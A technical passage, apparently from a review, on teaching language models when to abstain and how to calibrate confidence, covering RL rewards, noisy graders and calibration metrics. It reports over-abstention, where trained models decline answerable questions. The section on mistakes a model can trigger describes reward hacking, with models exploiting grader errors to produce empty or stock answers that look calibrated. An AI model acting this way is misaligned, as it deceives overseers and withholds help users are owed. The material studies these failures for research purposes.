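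Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with 500 questions that it could answer. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 in all three runs. When they forced it to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions, and the probability stayed at 1.000. In a single run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the probability fell just as fast and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps.

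These tests were designed to provoke the collapse. The model's first token had to mark its response as an answer or a refusal, and the mix of questions meant that answering everything lost points on average. Che and colleagues suggest that *TruthRL* avoided the collapse because answering everything probably didn't lose points on average with its training data. The results of Jha and colleagues fit this explanation. When it had to answer everything, Granite was right 47% of the time, and it mostly stopped answering once the threshold reached 50%. Qwen was right 68% of the time, above every threshold in the table, and kept answering. Before training starts, a developer can measure a model's accuracy when it has to answer everything and compare that with the planned threshold.

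GRPO can also cancel the developer's chosen penalty. Suppose seven of eight responses decline and the other is wrong, with a penalty of L. The mean reward is −L/8 and the standard deviation is L√7/8, so the wrong answer's advantage is −√7, or about −2.65, whatever L is. If the one answer is right instead, its advantage is +2.65. Once answers are rare, training therefore favors answering whenever the model is more than 50% likely to be right, even if the developer intended a threshold of 82%.

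As a remedy, Che and colleagues propose making the model answer every question in training and report a confidence, then applying the threshold for declining only when the model is in use. Their reward is RLCR with an extra point for right answers. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, this raised the share of questions answered from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy from 43% to 69%. They read the confidence from the model's internal state, so the result doesn't show that a written confidence would work as well.

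### Showing the model examples first

On a set of competition mathematics problems, Granite said "I don't know" in only 0.03% of its responses, too rarely for reinforcement learning to make the behaviour more common. After training with the three-way reward, it never said "I don't know" at all. Jha and colleagues therefore tried fine-tuning it on examples of declining before reinforcement learning. In one version, they replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". In the other, based on an earlier method called R-Tuning, they replaced the answers to questions that the model had got wrong.

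| Mathematics | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right among answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46% | 54% | 0% | 46% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 66% | 34% | 0% | 66% |
| Random examples first | 35% | 26% | 39% | 57% |
| Examples from its mistakes first | 21% | 34% | 44% | 39% |

Jha and colleagues point out that the random examples halved the wrong answers compared with the untrained model. But reinforcement learning alone is the fairer comparison, even though the runs used different credits. Compared with that, the random examples avoided 8 wrong answers per 100 questions but lost 31 right ones, which is only worthwhile if a wrong answer loses about four points. The examples from the model's mistakes did worse. They left the model declining about 60% of questions, and reinforcement learning didn't correct this.

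Random examples teach a model to decline regardless of what it knows, because the best prediction is then a 30% chance of "I don't know" on every question. The model declines more often, but its remaining answers are no more reliable. On the medical questions, random examples raised the share Granite declined from 7% to 21%, while the accuracy of its remaining answers went from 50% to 49%. The examples from Granite's mistakes made almost no difference on these questions.

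Fine-tuning on carefully chosen examples can fail in the same way. For the fine-tuning row of the *TruthRL* table, Wei and colleagues labeled a question "I don't know" only if Llama failed it in all 256 attempts. The trained model declined nearly half of the test questions, yet its answers were no more reliable than before. With Qwen2.5-7B, the same method raised accuracy on answered questions from 27% to 46%, and the three-way reward raised it to 59%.

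A model like this may have learned to decline certain topics or phrasings. A developer can test for this by forcing it to answer the questions it declined. If it gets them right about as often as the ones it didn't decline, its declining doesn't depend on whether it can answer correctly. The developer should repeat the test within each topic and with reworded questions, because a model that declines every medical question can pass the overall test if it would get most of them wrong.

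### Putting the threshold in the prompt

A fixed credit produces a model for one threshold. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) wanted a single model that worked at any threshold. They first put a random threshold t in each training prompt and deducted t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. This failed with Qwen3-4B, which declined about as often at every threshold and declined too much even at t = 0, where it should always answer.

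GRPO may be part of the reason. If every response in a group is an answer, the rewards take only two values, and the advantages do not depend on what those values are. The threshold therefore affects training only when at least one response in the group declines to answer.

Wu and colleagues then had the model answer every question and state its confidence. They averaged the reward over all thresholds, which gives the RLCR reward. A program declines for the model when the confidence is below t. They also tried taking the confidence from the critic, a second network that PPO trains to predict the reward. The table shows results on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems, with a smoothed version of the ECE.

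| | Accuracy | AUROC | Smoothed ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, correctness-only | 36% | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-4B, averaged thresholds | 40% | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-4B, critic | 39% | 0.88 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5 | 68% | 0.71 | 0.16 |

The small model's stated confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones better than GPT-5's did, with no loss of accuracy. Wu and colleagues call this a transferable skill because some of it carried over to SimpleQA, where the AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.70. But the model answered only 6% of those questions correctly, and its calibration error was 0.46. If it had declined whenever its confidence was below 50%, it would still have answered at least 40% of all the questions wrongly.

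### Training the model or selecting its answers

A developer can also leave the model alone and add a separate step that decides which answers to show. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compared both approaches with Qwen3-14B. They trained four versions of the model with reinforcement learning to answer or decline. For selection, the untrained model answered every question, and they tried two ways of filtering its answers:

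- A calibrated filter asks the same model whether the answer is true and converts its token probabilities into a confidence, using 500 graded answers.
- A learned selector starts from the same model, but trains it on 8,000 graded answers to recognise right ones before calibrating it in the same way.

The table combines results at thresholds of 65% and 85% on 2,000 questions from TriviaQA. At threshold t, a right answer scores 1 − t, a wrong answer scores −t, and declining scores 0.

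| | Answered | Wrong among answered | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, threshold in prompt | 79% | 43% | −0.141 |
| Best reinforcement-learning version | 28% | 22% | 0.009 |
| Calibrated filter | 20% | 23% | 0.024 |
| Learned selector | 31% | 15% | 0.042 |

The selector did best, and it beat the filter in all three training runs. Results for the reinforcement-learning versions varied too much between runs to show which version was better. Those versions also trained on only 504 questions, compared with 2,000 for the selector, so a longer run might have done better. But the selector took much less time, at under two hours for three runs, compared with nearly 24 hours for twelve reinforcement-learning runs.

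The calibration the selector learned on TriviaQA didn't carry over to NQ-Open, another set of factual questions. The selector scored −0.012 there and the filter −0.031, so declining every question would have scored higher than both. At a threshold of 65%, 46% of the selector's answers were wrong, when at most 35% should have been. It still ranked answers better than the untrained model did.

### Risk-coverage curves

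A risk-coverage curve plots the error rate among answered questions (the risk) against the share of questions answered (the coverage), so it shows all the trade-offs a system can offer rather than the single one measured by testing at one threshold. Model B's curve, for example, runs from 100% answered with 40% wrong to 50% answered with 10% wrong. Terven and colleagues measured these points on 200 TriviaQA questions. Each cell gives the share answered, then the share of those answers that were wrong.

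| Threshold | Learned selector | Calibrated filter | Best reinforcement-learning version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 46% / 16% | 47% / 23% | 30% / 27% |
| 75% | 34% / 11% | 24% / 17% | 30% / 28% |
| 85% | 19% / 7% | 0.5% / 0% | 29% / 27% |
| 90% | 10% / 2% | none | 27% / 24% |
| 95% | 1% / 0% | none | 25% / 25% |

The selector's error rate falls steadily as it answers fewer questions, so it is mostly declining the ones it should. If a system declined at random, its error rate would stay flat. At 60%, the selector and the filter answer about the same number of questions, but the selector makes fewer mistakes.

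The reinforcement-learning version barely reacts to the stated threshold, much like the model in the failed experiment of Wu and colleagues. When the threshold rose from 65% to 85% in the main test, the share of questions it answered fell by 2.0 percentage points. The reward may not have caused this drop, because the wording of the prompt was enough to produce a 2.2-point drop in a version whose reward ignored the threshold.

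### Answering despite signs of not knowing

Selection works because a model often has information about its own reliability that its answers don't reflect. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for this information in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used both ordinary questions and unanswerable ones, such as questions missing a necessary document.

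Nguyen and colleagues took the model's raw scores for its first token and subtracted the highest score among tokens that begin a phrase like "I don't know" from the highest among tokens that begin an answer. The sign of this margin matched whether the model then answered or declined in 97.6% of cases. The margin also separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it was still positive on 27% of the unanswerable questions (11% to 41% across models).

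They then found that about 5% of each network's components determine the margin. The components that favour answering tend to act in earlier layers, while those that favour declining act later and are often too weak to reverse the decision.

Strengthening either group of components mostly replaced one kind of mistake with the other. The table gives average rates for strengthening by up to three times.

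| | Answered an unanswerable question | Declined an answerable question |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Stronger declining components | 19.7% | 41.5% |
| Stronger answering components | 41.8% | 21.0% |

The two error rates add up to about 62% in every row, so the models became either more cautious or less cautious without getting better at telling questions that have answers from those that don't. Even strengthening the declining components a thousandfold didn't eliminate wrongful answers. Removing the answering components lowered the AUROC by 0.17, compared with 0.07 for random components and 0.03 for the declining ones. The answering components therefore seem to carry much of the information about which questions have answers.

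Reading these components worked better than strengthening them. A small network trained on their activity correctly decided whether to answer 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the sign of the margin. Most of the improvement came on answerable questions, where the share declined fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. These figures imply that the share of unanswerable questions answered fell only from about 30% to 25%. The study's unanswerable questions were all ones that nobody could answer from the information given, so it doesn't show whether the same components respond when a question has an answer that the model never learned.

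### How often released models decline

The company Artificial Analysis tests released models on difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers as a share of all wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. In the company's *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 11%.

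A model with a low hallucination rate doesn't necessarily know more. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but its net score (right answers minus wrong ones) was only 46. It answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, which is a hallucination rate of about 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54, with about 59% right and 5% wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 would be the better choice only for someone who considers a wrong answer less than about half as bad as a right answer is good.

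Leading models have improved quickly on this measure. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported a lowest rate of 28%, for Claude 4.5 Haiku, and the rates for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more than three times as high. In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 led on accuracy with 57%, but Artificial Analysis gave it a net score of 20, so it gave a wrong answer rather than declining on about 86% of the questions it didn't get right. Version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, so its figures aren't strictly comparable with these. On the earlier version, the best net score rose from 4.8 at launch to 44 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*.

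## Learning from data that contain mistakes, and whether this makes systems more robust

Training a model to answer, to decline or to state its confidence requires an answer key or a grader. Answer keys contain mistakes, and graders make them. A model that learns to match every mark also learns the mistakes, so it can do better by leaving some training examples unmatched. Whether it does depends on how the mistakes arise and on whether the system has to withstand wrong labels, unfamiliar inputs or inputs that an attacker has altered.

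### A price on each training mistake

Corinna Cortes and Vladimir Vapnik published the classic version of this idea, the soft-margin classifier, in 1995. It draws a boundary between two classes and tries to leave a wide empty strip, called the margin, on each side. A hard-margin classifier has to put every training example on the correct side of the strip. The soft margin allows exceptions at a price, C. If the labels y_i are +1 or −1, and example i gets the score w·x_i + b, the classifier minimises

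½‖w‖² + C × Σ max(0, 1 − y_i(w·x_i + b))

Minimising the first term keeps the weights w small, which widens the margin. The second term penalises each example according to how far it falls short of its own side of the margin.

Suppose a blood test gives five healthy patients a reading of 3 and five ill patients a reading of 7. The best boundary for these ten is 5. Then a clerk records an eleventh patient as healthy, although the patient is ill and has a reading of 6.

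| Price C | Boundary | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.9 | Labels all eleven patients healthy |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 5 | Overrides the clerk's mistake |
| 1 | 6 | Puts the eleventh patient exactly on the boundary |
| 2 or more | 6.5 | Matches every label |

A classifier that has to match every label would send home any ill patient with a reading between 5 and 6.5. If the penalty for mismatching a label is between 0.1 and 0.5, the wrong label has no effect. If the penalty is too low, the classifier ignores the ill patients as well, so developers usually try several penalties on examples held back from training.

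This works because the other patients' records outweigh a single isolated mistake. If the clerk had recorded ten ill patients with a reading of 6 as healthy, no penalty would move the boundary back to 5.

The formula also treats wrong labels and rare but correct ones the same way. If the eleventh patient really were healthy, a system trained with a low penalty would ignore a true exception. Language models have to learn many facts of this kind, such as birthdays that appear only once in the training text, and they would learn none of them if they dismissed single mentions as probable mistakes.

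### Fitting the noise and still predicting well

Large networks don't always do better by leaving noise unfitted. In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels of a standard set of photographs with random ones, and ordinary image networks still learned to match every label. The same networks predict well when they train on the true labels, so the ability to memorise random labels doesn't stop a network from learning real patterns.

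Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, asked when a learner can match noisy labels perfectly and still predict almost as well as possible. They studied linear regression with more features than examples, where many sets of weights match the data exactly and the learner picks the set with the smallest total size. They found that this learner can predict almost as well as possible only if the directions in the data that hardly matter for prediction greatly outnumber the examples.

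*Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) gives sufficient conditions for several ways of measuring the size of the weights. For the ordinary measure, they come down to three quantities that must approach 0 as the number of examples n grows:

- k / n, where k is the number of important directions
- ‖w*‖² × Σλ_i / n, where w* is the true set of weights and λ_i is the variance of the data along unimportant direction i
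- n × Σλ_i² / (Σλ_i)²

Suppose there are 1,000 examples, 10 important directions with a variance of 1, and a million unimportant directions with a variance of 0.00001 each. The three quantities are then 0.01, 0.01 × ‖w*‖² and 0.001. The learner matches each noisy label by putting a very small weight on each of the million unimportant directions. A new example has different values along those directions, so the small contributions nearly cancel. If the label noise has a variance of 1, these weights add only about 0.001 to the error. With 2,000 unimportant directions instead of a million, they would add about 1.

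These conditions depend on the data as much as on the learner, so a developer can't assume they hold. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) shows that the answer can differ greatly between Gaussian (bell-curve) data and other data, even for a well-studied learner that minimises the sum of the absolute values of its weights.

Accurate predictions also don't guarantee calibrated confidence. Once a network matches every training label, it can keep lowering the log loss by making its probabilities more extreme. With enough training, its confidence on new cases also drifts towards 100%, even if its accuracy stays the same.

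Fitting noise also makes a system easier to attack. In the example above, the weights on the million features have a combined length of about 10, and the features of a typical case have a combined length of about 3.2. The two point in unrelated directions, so the features usually change a prediction by only 0.03. But an attacker who knows the weights can change the prediction by 3.2 by shifting the features 0.32, a tenth of their usual length, in the direction of the weights. This shift would not affect a learner that ignored these features.

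### How wrong labels change confidence

Wrong labels change the confidence that a proper scoring rule rewards. Suppose someone flips 10% of yes-or-no labels at random. A case whose true probability of "yes" is p now has the label "yes" with probability

0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p

If 10% of binary labels are flipped at random, a label that is correct with probability 0.95 appears on 86% of such cases. A learner that scores well on these labels therefore reports 86% confidence. It never reports more than 90%, however clear the case, so it would decline everything at a confidence threshold of 0.9.

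Graders in reinforcement learning usually make one kind of mistake more often than the other. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of such mistakes. They write FP for the share of wrong answers that a grader accepts and FN for the share of right answers it rejects. If a grader's mistakes depend only on whether the answer is right, it accepts an answer that has probability p of being right with probability

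FP + J × p, where J = 1 − FP − FN

RLCR combines correctness with the Brier score in its reward, which the model maximizes by reporting this probability instead of p. The table shows the formula's results for random flips and for two graders from the survey, which were both measured on the same 500 mathematics problems.

| | FP | FN | J | Report when p is 20% | Report when p is 50% | Report when p is 95% |
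|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of labels flipped | 10% | 10% | 0.80 | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| Rule-based checker | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 | 18% | 45% | 85% |
| Language model as judge | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 | 44% | 59% | 81% |

The judge harms calibration the most. A model trained on its judgments would report 50% confidence in answers that are right only 33% of the time, so a user with a threshold of 0.5 would accept many answers she should reject. The rule-based checker makes the model slightly too cautious.

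A developer who knows both error rates can recover the true probability by subtracting FP from the reported confidence and dividing the result by J. With the judge, this division doubles any error in the reported confidence. If the error rates are the same for every question, the noise doesn't change the order of the confidences, so discrimination is preserved in principle. Discrimination may be lost if the rates differ between questions. Suppose a checker rejects 40% of right answers written as formulas and none written as numbers. A formula that is 90% likely to be right then gets a reported confidence of 54%, while a number that is 70% likely to be right gets 70%.

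An ordinary calibration test doesn't reveal any of this if it uses the same grader, because the reported confidences match the grader's verdicts. The developer needs some test answers with carefully checked labels. She should also measure the grader's error rates on the trained model's own answers, as Gupta and Joshi recommend, because graders can get worse as models improve. In their survey, one grader working without a reference answer rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's.

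### Random mistakes by graders

The same J determines how fast a model learns under a correctness-only reward. The difference in expected reward between a right and a wrong answer is 1 without grading errors and J with them. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts that a model still learns when J is above 0, only more slowly, drifts when J is 0, and gets worse when J is negative. Its experiments on programming tasks matched this prediction and also showed that accepting wrong answers does more harm than rejecting right ones. With J at 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most errors were rejected right answers and 14.6 when most were accepted wrong ones, compared with 20.8 without grading errors.

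Some models tolerate a surprising amount of random error. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on the 500 mathematics problems after training with the verdicts on 40% of questions reversed, compared with 75.9% after clean training. At 50%, where J is 0, it learned nothing. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where J is still 0.4, so J alone doesn't determine the outcome. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) also reports that tolerance varies by model and subject. Most of its combinations of the two stayed close to clean results with up to 30% of labels corrupted. Qwen models tolerated 70% in mathematics and science, but a Llama model got worse at 50%, as did Qwen on graph problems.

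*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) concludes that training can tolerate some grading errors, but its results depended on how the errors were distributed. Reversing every verdict in up to 15% of answer groups lowered scores by less than 2 points, but reversing 10% of individual verdicts lowered them by 3.0 to 4.7 points. The difference may arise because GRPO scores each answer relative to its group. If the grader reverses all eight verdicts in a group of right answers, the model learns nothing from the group. If it reverses only one, that right answer gets an advantage of −2.65. When 10% of individual verdicts are reversed, 57% of groups of eight contain at least one reversed verdict.

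Results with Qwen2.5-Math-7B need particular caution. Completely random rewards raised its score on the same mathematics problems by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but the Qwen model could reproduce 54.6% of the test problems when given only the first 60% of each, so its training data probably included many of them. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a model, 44 use one from the Qwen family.

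### Wrong answers that the model already prefers

Real mistakes are rarely random. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) studied labels taken from the model's own wrong answers. Earlier work had reported that a model could learn almost as well from such labels as from correct ones. Zhu and Kang checked the earlier data and found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong labels were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checker rejected a correct answer because it was in a different format.

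Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on only the 12,769 problems with wrong labels. Its accuracy was 8.5 to 10 points lower than after training on clean labels, and about the same as when it was rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format. The model received 149% more reward from the wrong labels than from correct ones because it already tended to give those wrong answers, so training made it repeat its own mistakes.

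The damage grew with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%. Zhu and Kang conclude that no level of noise is safe, but the 1.5-point drop could be chance because some of their tests have only a few dozen problems. Their result limits the optimistic studies more than it contradicts them. Independent errors partly cancel over many questions, while errors that match the model's habits add up.

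Zhu and Kang's most practical evidence comes from BIRD, a set of questions that a model has to turn into database queries. They corrected a random sample of 600 training examples and found mistakes in 372 (62%). Training on the corrected versions raised accuracy by 5.7 to 12.1 points across five models, the largest with 685 billion parameters. These are larger gains than most training methods in this field give.

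None of the five alternatives to GRPO that Zhu and Kang tried made up for bad labels. With half of the labels wrong, all five stayed 3.1 to 7.3 points below training on clean data. One was the correction from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), which adjusts the training signal for known error rates. It works well when a checker's errors follow the assumed pattern. In a test where the checker rejected right answers because of their format, it raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With wrong labels that followed the model's own errors, it failed even when Zhu and Kang gave it the true error rate.

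Older methods for classifiers also transfer badly to language models. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) points out that some estimate how often one class is mistaken for another, which is hard when the possible wrong answers are open-ended. Others treat the examples that the model fits most easily as clean. With data like Zhu and Kang's, that would keep many of the wrong labels.

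### Mistakes that the model can trigger

Grading errors do the most harm when a model can learn to cause them. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested this with arithmetic tasks and graders that accepted any answer containing a certain word. Accuracy fell to 0.6% with one such word and levelled off at 64.3% with another, compared with 85.6% under a correct grader.

The grader's initial error rate is a poor predictor of this collapse. If the word appears in 1% of wrong answers at first, the grader accepts only 1% of wrong answers by mistake, and J is about 0.99. Training then makes the word more common because the grader always rewards it. When the grader accepted only 80% of wrong answers containing the word that had caused the collapse, training slowed down a lot, but accuracy no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the model didn't exploit the mistake, probably because honest answers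 soon received more reward.

The same thing happens without planted errors. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run with a language model as judge in which 94% of responses turned into the same stock phrase. With another judge, 5 of 10 runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers. A reward for calibrated confidence would not prevent this. If the judge accepts empty answers 95% of the time, the model gets the most reward by giving empty answers and stating 95% confidence, and it looks perfectly calibrated in any test that uses the same judge.

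### Softening the training targets

Some developers deliberately make the training labels less certain. In label smoothing, the learner trains towards a target such as 90% for the labelled class instead of 100%. *Human behavior alignment to improve the robustness of deep neural networks* reports that ordinary smoothing worked best with a target of 85% for the correct class and the other 15% spread over the remaining classes.

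With two classes, a target of 90% has exactly the same effect on the average log loss as flipping 10% of the labels at random. The loss for a case labelled "yes" is

−0.9 ln q − 0.1 ln(1 − q)

which is what the learner would pay on average if one such label in ten were wrong. Smoothing therefore also turns a true 95% into a report of 86%, but without the randomness of real flips. It can help a network that would otherwise drift towards 100%. A learner that is already calibrated becomes underconfident.

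Focal loss reduces confidence in another way. Tsung-Yi Lin and colleagues introduced it in 2017 for finding objects in images, where easy background examples vastly outnumber the rest. If the learner gives the labelled class probability q, the loss is

−(1 − q)^γ × ln q

The focal loss equals the log loss when γ is 0. A higher γ shrinks the loss on examples the learner already gets right. The loss is then no longer a proper score, so the reported probability that minimizes expected loss generally differs from the true probability.

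| True probability | Log loss | Log loss with 90% targets | Focal loss, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 70% | 66% | 58% |
| 95% | 95% | 86% | 75% |
| 99% | 99% | 89% | 85% |

Both methods preserve the order of the true probabilities, so a developer who knows which loss produced the reported probabilities can convert them back. In practice, though, a network never fits its loss exactly, so she would do better to fit the conversion on checked examples.

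Focal loss is a poor choice when the labels contain mistakes. Suppose a learner always assigns 95% probability to the correct class. Under the log loss, a wrong label pulls on the learner's log-odds 19 times as hard as a right one. Under focal loss with γ at 2, it pulls about 3,000 times as hard. Focal loss makes the learner less confident, but it also concentrates training on the wrong labels, which is the opposite of what the soft margin does.

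### A warm-up on random noise

Cheon and Paik (2024), of KAIST in South Korea, apply noise before the real training starts. They took the idea from the developing brain, where neurons fire spontaneously before the senses provide any input. Their study, *Pretraining with random noise for uncertainty calibration*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026.

In the warm-up, a network trains on images of random noise, each with a label drawn at random from ten classes. The images and labels are new at every step and have no connection, so there is nothing to memorise. The network can lower its loss only by moving its predictions towards 10% for every class. Without the warm-up, a network with random starting weights favours some classes and gives confident answers before it has learned anything.

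Cheon and Paik then trained the networks on between 500 and 32,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, a set with ten categories such as cats and trucks. The networks were small, with two to six layers. The warm-up reduced calibration error at every depth and amount of data, and it helped most with deep networks and little data, where overconfidence is usually worst. In ten six-layer networks trained on 4,000 photographs, average confidence no longer differed significantly from accuracy. Accuracy also rose, but this doesn't explain the whole improvement in calibration, because the warmed-up networks were better calibrated than ordinary networks with the same accuracy.

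They also tested the trained networks on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten categories. Ordinary networks were often highly confident about them. The networks with a warm-up had confidence closer to 10%, the lowest possible with ten categories, and their confidence separated the house numbers from the familiar photographs significantly better.

The method takes little compute and needs no extra data, so it is worth trying on small classifiers. However, Cheon and Paik did not compare it with temperature scaling, so it isn't clear that it beats the simplest correction. They name random starting weights as an underlying cause of overconfidence. They also expect the method to work for language models, which they didn't test. That seems doubtful, because much of the damage to a language model's calibration comes after pre-training, and the effect of a warm-up before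 pre-training would have to last through all the later training.

### What becomes more robust

Tolerating training mistakes protects a system against wrong labels when the mistakes are scattered and correct examples outnumber them. It does not protect against mistakes that follow a pattern, and it lowers accuracy when the unusual examples are correct. A developer should therefore relabel a random sample first, to see how many mistakes there are and whether they follow a pattern. Repairs can add little training time. Gupta and Joshi describe a method that sends only the rejected answers to a small second checker. It raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer.

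Not fitting every training example does little to lower a system's confidence on unfamiliar inputs. In the blood-test example, the soft-margin classifier gives a reading of 7 a score of 1 and a reading of 100 a score of 47.5, so it is most certain about a patient unlike any it has seen. Smoothed labels lower confidence on familiar and unfamiliar cases alike. Cheon and Paik's warm-up did lower confidence on unfamiliar images in particular, but it trains on meaningless inputs rather than accepting wrong labels on real ones. Good calibration on familiar cases doesn't guarantee lower confidence on unfamiliar ones, so developers have to test for that separately.

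The case for tolerating mistaken labels as a defence against attackers is mixed. When the blood-test classifier fits the clerk's mistake, an attacker can change an ill patient's diagnosis by lowering the reading from 7 to just under 6.5. With the boundary at 5, the reading has to fall by more than 2. But the lower boundary also makes it easier to make a healthy patient look ill, because the reading has to rise by 2 instead of 3.5. This example and the one with a million features suggest that fitting noise creates weak points, but both use simple linear models and don't show how much a large network would gain from tolerating mistakes. During reinforcement learning, the model being trained can exploit a grader's mistakes as an attacker would, and then tolerating them is dangerous even when they are rare.

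## Checking that the trained confidence can be relied on

After training, a developer has to test the model's confidence on new questions, using labels she has checked carefully. A low ECE on one test set is weak evidence that the confidence is reliable. The score may be partly due to chance or the choice of bins, and overconfidence on some questions may cancel underconfidence on others. She should first check that she has enough data, because the later checks split the same answers into smaller and smaller groups.

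### Enough answers

Suppose a model gives 50 answers at 80% confidence, and each really has an 80% chance of being right. The standard error of the share that turns out right is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) = 0.057

or about 6 points. A calibrated model could easily get anything from 70% to 90% of these answers right, so a result of 72% is no reason to retrain. Getting the standard error down to 1 point takes 1,600 answers at that confidence.

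The ECE averages the absolute gaps, so chance gaps in different bins can't cancel, and even a perfectly calibrated model will usually score above zero. If such a model gives 500 answers, spread evenly over ten bins, its ECE will be about 0.045 on average. With 1,000 answers it will be about 0.03, the figure Damani and colleagues reported for RLCR on 1,000 HotpotQA questions. That is an excellent result, but a test of that size probably couldn't distinguish RLCR's calibration from perfect calibration.

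High confidence levels take the most data to check. If 100 answers at 99% confidence all turn out right, the real error rate could still be 3%, since a model with that rate gives 100 correct answers in a row about one time in 20. Ruling out an error rate above 1% takes roughly 300 answers with no mistakes.

How reliably a test measures discrimination depends more on the number of wrong answers than on the total number of questions. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.956 for the confidence one model stated on 100 trivia questions. The model made only nine mistakes, so the AUROC could have changed noticeably if a couple of them had been different.

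Testing on more questions won't remove the effect of the prompt's wording. When Meyer and colleagues reworded the request for confidence without changing its meaning, confidence in the same answers moved by 4 to 8 points on average. At a threshold of 0.8, this reversed 4% to 9% of the decisions to accept or reject an answer. The developer should therefore test the exact prompt her users will get, plus a few rewordings.

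### A measure that doesn't jump

The usual measure, ECE, can also mislead when there is plenty of data. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two equally common cases, one where the answer is always wrong and one where it is always right. A model that gives both answers 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0. If it gives 49% to the wrong answer and 51% to the right one, each confidence moves by one point in the correct direction, but the ECE rises to 0.49.

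Sorting the confidences into bins doesn't solve this. Ten equal bins have a boundary at 50%, so the two cases fall in different bins and the ECE is 0.49. With eleven equal bins, both cases fall in the middle bin and the ECE is 0. Real comparisons have the same weakness. Błasiok and colleagues cite two studies in which changing the number of bins could change which model looked better calibrated.

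They propose a different standard, the average amount by which the confidences would have to change to become perfectly calibrated. In the example this is 0.01. Nobody can compute it from confidences and outcomes alone, but the smooth calibration error comes close enough to be useful. It is the largest possible value of

average of w(confidence) × (outcome − confidence)

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The weight w can be anything between −1 and 1, but it can't change faster than the confidence does. Without that last condition, w could be −1 at 49% and +1 at 51%, and the result would be the ECE of 0.49. With it, the two weights can differ by at most 0.02, and the result is

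½ × 0.49 × 0.02 = 0.0049

So a tiny change in confidence now makes only a tiny difference to the score.

However, a smooth error of s guarantees only that the true distance is between s/2 and 4√(2s). If s is 0.005, the true distance could be as large as 0.4. A large smooth error therefore proves that a model is miscalibrated, but a small one is weaker evidence that it is calibrated. Błasiok and colleagues prove that every measure based only on confidences and outcomes has a gap of this kind between its bounds.

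In practice the developer can use a version that averages the errors over neighbouring confidences. According to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), the width of the neighbourhood is set automatically, and bootstrapping gives the score's margin of error. To bootstrap, she repeatedly draws a new test set at random from the old one, with repeats allowed, and recomputes the score each time. Answers to the same question should stay together, because they aren't independent. If she has to report a binned ECE, Błasiok and colleagues recommend shifting the bin boundaries at random and adding the bin width to the result, which gives an upper bound on the true distance from calibration. With ten bins that adds 0.1, so an ECE of 0.03 shows only that the model is within 0.13 of calibration.

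Careless handling of missing data can make any calibration measure misleading. *SMARTCAL* (2024), a study of models that use tools, recorded a confidence of 0 whenever it couldn't extract tool use from a model's written reasoning. One model got almost everything wrong, so these zeros made it look perfectly calibrated.

### Errors that cancel between groups

A model can pass all of these tests and still mislead everyone who uses it. Suppose it answers 1,000 medical questions, 500 in English and 500 in Welsh. In each language, it gives 70% confidence to half its answers and 30% to the rest.

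| | Right at 70% confidence | Right at 30% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| English | 90% | 50% |
| Welsh | 50% | 10% |
| Both together | 70% | 30% |

The model in the last row is perfectly calibrated overall, so its ECE and smooth error are both 0. But it is 20 points underconfident on every English question and 20 points overconfident on every Welsh one. If a Welsh speaker accepts answers with confidence above 60%, half of those answers will be wrong.

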